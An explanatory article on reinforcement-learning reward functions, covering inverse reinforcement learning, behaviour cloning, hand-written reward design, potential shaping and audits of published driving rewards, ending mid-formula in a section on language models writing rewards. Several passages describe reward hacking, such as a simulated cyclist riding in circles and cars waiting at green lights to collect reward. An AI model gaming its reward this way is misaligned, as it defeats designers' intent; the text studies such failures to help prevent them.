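# Hand-written reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

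## Reward functions and the two ways to obtain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to what the agent does, and someone has to supply that function. This is easy for chess, where *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder for the paper's other examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, because no such scoring exists for them and the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't provide one.

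A designer can write a reward function by hand, deciding what to measure and how much each measurement should count. The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the designer records an expert at the task and infers a reward function that would explain what the expert did. Both approaches use the same mathematical model of the task.

### The Markov decision process

For example, a driver on a country road with slow lorries is in one of two states in any given minute, behind a lorry or on open road. Behind a lorry, the driver can follow or try to overtake, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. On open road, the only action is to drive on, and the driver catches up with another lorry with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for each minute of open road, 0 for each minute of following, and −2 for each attempt to overtake, because of the risk and the fuel.

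These states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, together with a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two minutes from now counts as 0.81.

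A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver might always overtake, or might toss a coin behind every lorry to decide whether to overtake. The return of a single drive is its discounted total reward. Because the return depends partly on chance, the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The action value is the expected return if the driver takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards.

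The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $R$ is the reward, $P$ the transition probability and $s'$ the next state:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. For the driver with γ = 0.9, the equation gives about 7.03 for open road and 3.74 for being behind a lorry. Following for a minute before overtaking is worth only about 3.4, so the best policy is to overtake at once. With γ = 0.5, the driver does better to stay behind the lorry, because overtaking lowers the immediate reward and the higher rewards that follow are discounted more steeply.

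With two states, one can solve the equation on paper. For larger problems, a computer can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Rawat and Rust note that each pass reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. This method requires the transition probabilities. An agent that lacks them can use Q-learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes as a sampled version of the same calculation. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates converge on the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

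### Features and weights

The driver's reward has a simple structure. It is a weighted sum of two measurements, whether the car is on open road (weight 1) and whether the driver is attempting to overtake (weight −2). Such measurements are features, and a reward that adds them up is a linear reward:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $\phi_i$ is one of them and $w_i$ is its weight. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what might go into a reward for motorway driving: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. In a footnote, they add that the true reward in driving is perhaps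 "personal happiness", which is very hard to express as a function of the car's state.

Both approaches can use the linear form. A designer sets the weights directly, while an inference algorithm estimates them from demonstrations. In the classic versions of both, a person still picks the features. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which a remote-controlled helicopter flew advanced manoeuvres using a reward over 24 features that was learned from an expert pilot.

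Linearity also makes the value of a policy a weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. A driver who starts behind a lorry and always overtakes can expect about 7.91 discounted minutes of open road and 2.09 discounted attempts at overtaking. Applying the weights gives 7.91 − 2 × 2.09, which matches the earlier 3.74 up to rounding. The feature expectations depend only on the road and the policy, so an observer can estimate them by watching the driver, without knowing the weights.

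### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Behaviour cloning is a shortcut that trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state without using a reward, treating the expert's recorded choices as labelled examples.

| Method | Starts from | Returns |
|---|---|---|
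| Reinforcement learning | An environment and a reward | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | An environment and demonstrations | A reward |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | A policy |

The inverse problem has a less definite answer than the forward one. Suppose an observer knows the road, the discount factor and the reward of 1 for open road, and sees the driver overtake at every opportunity. If the driver never makes a mistake, the observer can conclude that the penalty for attempting to overtake is less than about 3.8, but any penalty below that fits the recordings equally well. The conclusion also depends on a behavioural model in which drivers never make mistakes, and real drivers do not satisfy it.

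Engineers posed the problem long before machine learning researchers took it up. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman started from a given control law and sought all the performance indices (the control theorist's counterpart of a reward) for which that law is optimal. He fully analyzed a narrow class of systems, those with linear dynamics, one control variable and quadratic losses. Economists came to the problem separately. In 1987 John Rust extended statistical models of one-off choices to sequences of choices and applied them to the replacement of bus engines, which helped found the field of dynamic discrete choice. According to Rawat and Rust, the economists' models and the machine-learning ones have since converged on much the same equations.

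The machine-learning branch begins with Russell's three-page paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, one application Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is difficult to specify. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They wrote that the method could be used to find out what a natural system is optimising or to acquire a skill from someone who has it.

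Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older term "inverse optimal control" to "inverse reinforcement learning", because reinforcement learning proper treats the environment as unknown, while these methods typically take it as known and only the reward as missing. The complaint is fair, and the assumption matters in practice because the classic algorithms need a model of the environment as well as the demonstrations.

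### Why infer a reward at all

Behaviour cloning seems the obvious way to make a car drive like the expert. It needs no features and no model of the road. Its best-known weakness is that the learner's actions determine what it observes next.

Bagnell's example is a driving video game. A person drives some laps while the computer records screen images and steering angles, and a simple linear model learns to predict the angle from the image. The model works by the usual standards of machine learning, since it fits the data and its error on held-out images is close to its training error. But when it steers the car, it fails three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixes this. A small steering error moves the car away from the centre of the road. The person rarely drove there, so the training data contain few such images, the next prediction is worse, and the car moves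 further off.

The standard analysis assumes that the model errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, over a drive of T decisions. If errors did not affect later states, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But one early error can lead to mistakes in every later decision, so the guarantee for plain cloning weakens to the order of T²ε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a hundred, the expected number of mistakes would be one if errors did not affect later states, but the guarantee for cloning allows on the order of 100. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that expert demonstrations are often imperfect, and a faithful copy reproduces the imperfections.

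How bad the drift gets depends on the task. It tends to be mild when states and actions are discrete, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that changing only the training loss can remove the penalty for long tasks. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system's dynamics are stable. It also shows that expert data with good coverage of the possible states prevents this, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may help.

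The main problem with cloning may be that the learner cannot match the expert, however many examples it gets. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning on simulated bodies whose controller sees only part of the state. The clones were competitive on an easier walking task but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog, where their errors grew with the length of the run. Earlier work on similar tasks, in which the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly, had found little such growth.

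The usual remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), does not need a reward function. The learner drives, the expert records the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. In Bagnell's game this brought failures close to zero per lap with the same number of labelled examples, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats it as a standard method. However, an expert must remain available to correct a bad driver. A reward function removes that need because it assigns a score to every state, and the agent can practise against it in a simulator. It is harder to know whether the scores are right in states the expert never visited.

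The better argument for the reward is that it remains useful when the environment changes. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they acknowledge that the whole field presupposes this. In the lorry example, suppose oncoming traffic gets heavier and an attempt to overtake now succeeds with probability 0.3. A clone of the old driver keeps overtaking, with an expected return of about −2.4 from behind a lorry. An agent that has the reward can solve the Bellman equation again for the new road and find that following is now best, with a return of 0. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

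### Performing like the expert and knowing what the expert wants

People who infer rewards are after one of two things, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

The more modest aim is an agent that performs as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward. The learned reward is then only a tool for producing the policy, and it can be wrong as long as the policy performs well. An agent whose feature expectations, or discounted totals, match the driver's (7.91 for open road and 2.09 for overtaking) earns the same value as the driver whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact, and they say that it may never recover the expert's reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points to a 2007 game-theoretic variant by Syed and Schapire whose policy can outperform the human it learned from.

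The more ambitious aim is to learn what the expert wants. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) name preference elicitation as a case where knowing the reward is a goal in itself. Economists nearly always want this, because they ask how people would behave under conditions that have not yet occurred. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes, which a model that only reproduced current car buying could not have done. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

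The two aims call for different tests. To measure performance, Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the value of the learned policy with the value of the expert's, both under the true reward. This is possible only in experiments where the researcher already knows the true reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number doesn't help, because doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change which policy is best. A better test of a learned preference is whether it predicts the expert's behaviour in a new setting. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of prediction as the motive for inferring rewards.

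A reward can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the observer on the country road infers a cost of 1 for overtaking, when the true cost is 2. The observer can't detect the mistake on the original road, because overtaking is the best policy under either cost, and an agent trained on either drives exactly as the driver does. On the busier road, the true cost makes the driver stay behind the lorry, but an observer using the inferred cost would predict that the driver will pull out.

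## Writing a reward function by hand

To write the reward for the country road by hand, a designer has to think of including overtaking and know how much to penalize it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for driving might need to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car.

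### From an outcome to a weighted sum

The designer starts by stating the outcome in words. Knox and colleagues condense the textbook advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For a self-driving car, one outcome is arriving without a collision. Staying in the middle lane usually helps achieve that, but a car that earns reward for staying there may do so even when a pedestrian steps into the road.

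The next step is to find something measurable for each part of the outcome. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides this into two parts, first deriving measurable variables from each objective and then keeping a subset that is easy to measure and still represents them all. Even an obvious measurement can fail to reflect which outcomes people prefer. Knox and colleagues consider scoring progress as the fraction of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second as a ride service.

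The terms then need a common scale, because metres, seconds and collisions can't be added directly. In the reward table for a walking robot in *HORIZON* (2026), the weight on matching the commanded speed is 1.25 and the weight on joint acceleration is −0.00000025. The acceleration term may still matter, because its weight multiplies a sum of squared accelerations that can be very large, so one can't tell from the weights alone how much each term matters. *RDA* (2026), a system in which a language model writes reward code, avoids this by instructing the model to map every term to the range from 0 to 1 before weighting it, and to add one large reward for success.

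Knox and colleagues suggest money as an alternative scale. It would make separate weights unnecessary, and some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Others would be harder to find, such as the price of a passenger's fright when the car brakes later than expected.

Without prices, the designer has to choose weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* fits them to people's stated preferences, but the usual method is trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published driving rewards how they had designed them. All eight groups that answered had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

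### A reward for a riderless bicycle

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleRL*, give an unusually complete account of a hand-written reward. They trained a controller in simulation for a bicycle that balances by steering alone, and then ran it on a real 25-kilogram bicycle. Fifty times a second, the controller receives a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
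| Survival | 1 while the bicycle is up | 1 |
| Speed | exp(−0.25 × speed error) | 3 |
| Heading | exp(−0.1 × heading error) | 5 |
| Effort | minus the size of the command to the motors | 1 |
| Jerkiness | minus the change in the command since the last step | 2 |

The survival term rewards the bicycle for not falling over. The speed and heading terms reward following the operator's instructions, and the exponential puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect match scores 1, and a speed error of one metre per second scores 0.78. The last two terms are penalties that discourage violent and jittery steering. A bicycle that held its speed and heading perfectly with no effort would receive a reward of 9 per step. Liu and colleagues gave the two tracking terms more weight than survival so that the controller would not just stand still.

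They also had to decide when to end an episode, which is one training run of the bicycle. They ended each episode after 64 seconds, or as soon as the bicycle leaned more than 45 degrees.

The last steps are to train an agent and inspect the result. Liu and colleagues retrained the controller with one term removed at a time. Without the heading term, the average heading error rose from 1.15 to 6.30 degrees. Without the jerkiness penalty, the heading error doubled and the speed error tripled, although that term includes neither speed nor heading. Removing the survival term made almost no difference to balance, probably because the controller already receives a reward of up to 8 per step for tracking while the bicycle is upright. They then varied each weight separately, from a tenth to five times its chosen value. The original settings generally gave the best compromise, but a better combination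 could still exist because they didn't vary weights together. On the real bicycle, the controller kept its balance in 95% of trials, compared with 99.9% in simulation.

### Discounting and the end of an episode

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 90% of its value at one step per second, but less than 1% at 50 steps per second. Published papers often omit such details. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length.

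Termination rules can change the goal. In the bicycle reward, a fall carries no penalty, but it ends the episode, so the controller loses all later reward. This discourages falling because staying upright brings more reward than penalty. Suppose instead that a designer wants a cyclist to hurry to a destination 50 seconds away. The reward function deducts 1 for every second, adds 10 for arriving, and deducts 20 for a fall, which ends the episode. Without discounting, riding to the destination scores −40 and falling over immediately scores −20, so the best policy is to fall over immediately.

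A larger penalty for falling would fix this, but a reward for staying upright might not. If the cyclist earns 1 for each second upright, and arriving ends the episode, the best policy is to stay away from the destination until time runs out. Liu and colleagues could safely use such a reward because their bicycle has no destination. On the country road, adding 10 to every reward left the best policy unchanged, but only because the drive never ended. If the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, adding a positive constant to each step's reward favours longer episodes, and subtracting it favours shorter ones.

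The same arithmetic applies to published rewards. The driving reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) deducts 500 for a collision, which ends the episode, and 20 for every step off the road. Before discounting, the penalty for 25 steps off the road equals the penalty for a collision, so a car that couldn't get back on the road would lose less reward by colliding with something soon. The training environment limits this problem by ending the episode after one second of continuous off-road driving.

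In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) punished a simulated car mainly by ending the episode. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just covered, up to 100 points in total. Speeding or drifting out of lane reduces its reward for that step, while a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. They kept the deduction small so that an untrained car, which crashes constantly, would not learn to stay parked.

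The method failed in a second simulator, whose scenes last only 15 seconds. A car could finish its route before the scene ended, and then it had no reward left to lose. The trained cars drove aggressively, making quick progress and taking less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by assigning 60 of the 100 points to surviving until the end of the scene.

### Sparse and dense rewards

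A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, with perhaps a single point for success. It stays close to the designer's aim, because the agent can earn it only by succeeding, but learning from it is slow. If a task takes 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every failure gets the same reward. A dense reward also gives credit along the way, such as for getting closer to the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise and rewards that match what the designer wants.

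In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much a sparse reward hinders learning on a small grid crossed by a line of lava with one gap in it. The agent saw only the squares near it and earned a reward only at the goal. After three million steps, it reached the goal in 76% of test episodes, averaged over ten training runs. In one of those runs, it never learned the task. The agent soon stopped walking into the lava, and most of its later failures came from running out of time without finding the gap.

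The drawback of a dense reward is harder to see, because the agent's score can rise while its behaviour gets worse. Jaeger and colleagues compared their route-completion reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving system whose reward adds up separate terms for matching a target speed, position and orientation. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward for matching it. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time, and some cars learned to stop at a green light and wait for it to turn red. In many runs the cars stopped doing this with further training, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

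Which reward produced the better driver depended on how much data went into each learning update. The scores below are out of 100 and combine route completion with penalties for infractions:

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many dense terms | 34 | 2 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates, the cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, since a parked car already scores well for position and orientation. The route-completion reward gives the car a little for every metre, so it isn't strictly sparse, but it contains no hints about how to drive. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples, their score rose to 64. This result comes from one task, but it suggests that the hints in a dense reward become less useful as simulated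 data becomes easier to generate.

Many designers combine the two kinds. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), walking robots get most of their reward from success and failure at the end of an episode, with smaller terms at each step for details such as posture and foot contacts.

### Riding in circles

In the best-known failure of a progress bonus, a simulated bicycle rider learned to ride in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the rider to balance and then to reach a goal. At first they gave it a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell discussed the example in their 1999 paper, which gave the standard remedy.

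A bonus for moving closer to the goal can make circling worth more than arriving. For example, a cyclist on a grid of streets starts three blocks west of the goal. Arriving earns 10 and ends the ride, and every block that brings the cyclist closer earns a bonus of 1. With γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal earns 2.97 in bonuses and 9.80 for arriving, or 12.77 in total. But the cyclist could instead ride one block east, then north, west and south, which leads back to the start. The first and last of these moves bring the cyclist closer to the goal, so each lap earns two bonuses, and riding laps forever is worth about 50.

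Potential shaping removes the profit. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and adds this to the task reward:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The cyclist now gains by moving to a state with higher potential and loses by moving back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

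The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends, the last state's term, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, is zero because the designer sets the potential to zero in states that end the episode. If the episode never ends, this term approaches zero as $T$ grows, as long as the potential is bounded. The total is therefore $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

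If the potential in the cyclist example is minus the number of blocks to the goal, the four moves of a lap now earn 1.02, −0.97, −0.96 and 1.03. After discounting, one lap earns 0.12 and circling forever earns 3.00. Riding straight to the goal also earns 3.00 from shaping, plus the reward for arriving.

| | Task reward | Total with progress bonus | Total with potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
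| Straight to the goal | 9.80 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| Round the block forever | 0 | 50.00 | 3.00 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a one-sided progress bonus on two grid tasks, including the lava grid. By their calculation, an agent could earn up to about 2.0 by shuttling between two neighbouring squares, but a task reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal. In all 20 training runs, the agent failed to learn to reach the goal, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode.

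Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus based on the state, action and next state doesn't have the potential form, there is some environment and task reward for which the best policy with the bonus is not the best without it. So when a designer knows neither the transition probabilities nor the task reward, only a bonus with the potential form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses can still work in a particular task. For example, if arriving earned 1,000 instead of 10, the cyclist would do best to ride straight to the goal even with the one-sided bonus.

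### What the choice of potential changes

The theorem doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's action-value estimates at the potential. The potential is in effect the designer's first guess at how good each state is, and the ideal guess would be the optimal value function $V^*$. The best action in every state would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew $V^*$ would have little need to train an agent, and in practice the potential is usually something crude, such as distance.

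The choice of distance measure affects how well shaping works. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar based one potential on the shortest walkable path, which leads through the gap. It raised average success from 76% to 93%, and all ten runs learned the task. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, produced no clear improvement over the sparse reward. But on an easier grid with a narrower field of view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. The researchers tested one explanation, which did not hold up, and left the cause open.

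Shaping can also make training more dangerous. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent halfway to the goal then has a potential of −0.5. If it steps into the lava, the episode ends, the potential becomes zero, and the agent immediately receives +0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so walking into lava is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps of training, 53% of episodes with this potential ended in lava, compared with 23% under the sparse reward.

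## Testing and revising hand-written rewards

A designer can catch many mistakes in a reward function before training an agent by imagining a few outcomes and adding up the reward each would earn. Knox and colleagues developed eight simple checks and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail and usually wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

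### Eight checks on a reward function

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term that rewards a way of driving, not an outcome | Shaping terms in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse outcome that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash risk at which driving is no better than staying parked | Too high in all 9 |
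| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises their score | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that no term measures | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the agent behaved well | All 8 groups that described their method |
| Incomplete description | An unstated discount factor, step length or ending rule | 9 of 10 papers |

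A reward has a definite flaw if it fails the check for shaping, preference order, risk tolerance or loopholes. The other four checks only give warnings. Redundant terms, for example, may be harmless, but if one term deducts points for collisions and another for repair bills, the designer has counted the same damage twice and may not realise how large the combined penalty is.

Shaping terms were very common. One reward deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Others rewarded overtaking, or steering straight at all times. Potential shaping would have kept such hints from changing the best policy. But in the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms, no research group guaranteed that the best policy would stay the same or explained which terms were hints and which were goals. Only one group discussed harm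 from shaping. Its racing cars took poor lines around the track because the reward favoured the middle. The table lists this as the subtle loophole.

### The price of a crash

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. But the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate. One of those seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for a collision that wrecked the car. They estimated that crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501 and staying parked scored 0.

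A reward can fail this check and still train a good driver. One example is the route-completion reward that Jaeger and colleagues used, which gives 49 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Finishing the route scores 100, so a car that can finish gains nothing by crashing. The flaw matters when the car might not finish and has to decide whether to set out.

The risk check covers that decision. Suppose a finished trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −100. If the probability of a crash is $q$, the expected reward for setting out is

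$$10(1-q)-100q = 10-110q$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is below 1/11, so the best policy is to drive even if one trip in twelve ends in a crash. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless the risk is below one in a million, the penalty has to be 10 × 999,999, or almost 10 million. Only the ratio of the penalty to the reward matters, so a penalty of 100 would also work if a finished trip earned about 0.0001.

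Knox and colleagues ran the same calculation on the two rewards that had passed the preference check. For the first, which was for crossing a road junction, they estimated that a successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash halfway across scored −10.1, and waiting until time ran out scored −1. Crossing was therefore better than waiting if fewer than about one attempt in six ended in a crash. The second reward was stricter, but it still favoured driving over staying put if the car crashed less than once per kilometre. They roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once every 2,000 kilometres.

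A penalty of 10 million could teach an untrained car never to move, so Jaeger and colleagues kept theirs small. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting either with a policy that already drives tolerably or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. The smaller penalty would only be a training aid, and the true reward would stay fixed throughout. They didn't test either idea.

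### Reward hacking

Some flaws show up only after training. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the given reward without doing what the designer intended, as the cyclist did by riding round the block to collect progress bonuses. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed reward. In a post on the subject, DeepMind also attributed such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a fault in the learning algorithm.

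To test for a loophole, the designer takes a recording of the suspicious behaviour, edits out that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the two scores. If the worse version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the cars that stopped at green lights and waited for red, the designer would compare the original drive with the same drive minus the stop. Knox and colleagues think they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. Small loopholes are harder to notice, since they only make the agent somewhat worse than it could have been.

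*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a mathematical definition of hackability. A proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. The cyclist's progress bonus is hackable because switching from the direct route to endless circling raises the total reward including the bonus but lowers the task reward.

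The paper shows that natural ways of simplifying the true reward into a proxy often leave room for hacking. It concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. This also applies to rewards from inverse reinforcement learning, which the paper advises treating as aids to training a policy, not as specifications of the goal.

### Overfitting by trial and error

When a trained agent misbehaves, most designers change the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how this practice affects the reward. In its survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

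The test task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

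Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards by training ten Q-learning agents on each and counting the steps without hunger. They then repeated the test with one setting of the algorithm changed. The new rankings of the rewards had almost nothing in common with the old ones, though they would have stayed roughly the same if some rewards were simply better than others. Agreement between rankings at different discount factors was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, gave an agreement of 0.11.

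With only ten agents per reward, some of this disagreement must be noise among rewards of similar quality. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the comparisons with 1,000 new agents. One reward gave −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, where it gave 0.1. Over 400,000 steps of training, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, compared with about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

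Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on 107 rewards written by experts. For most pairs of algorithms, the rankings of the rewards were nearly unrelated, and the highest agreement was 0.25. On one reward, agents trained with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million. Agents trained on the same reward with A2C, which adjusts the policy more directly, averaged 107. When they repeated this comparison with 30 new agents per algorithm, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

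The experts were 30 people from four American research universities, mostly PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. They tried about four rewards each. 97% of the experts added shaping, even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the obvious reward, which gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

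Booth and colleagues later retested all the rewards that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Of the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that beat their final one by at least 20,000 steps out of a million under at least one algorithm. This is a lenient test of overfitting, because a reward has to win under only one algorithm to count, but some of the losses were large. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 steps under DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

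A more basic problem was that 16 of the 30 submitted rewards were wrong. Even a perfect learner would not have done the task in every layout of the grid. One participant's reward shows the usual mistake:

| | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The participant's reward | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant's ranking of the four states from worst to best sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking is usually hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 at almost every step. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 per step until it gets back to the water. In the study, 83% of participants described weighing up states as this participant did, while 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

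The study covers one toy problem, and most of its experts were students. A larger task would give designers more features to get wrong, though they would presumably also spend more than an hour on it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer can then tune the second version freely and judge the result with the first.

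### Language models that write the reward

Researchers sometimes call this cycle of training and tweaking "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026, covers systems that give the student's part to a language model. It uses a formulation that goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, who also invented the hungry and thirsty agent:

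$$R^*\in\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

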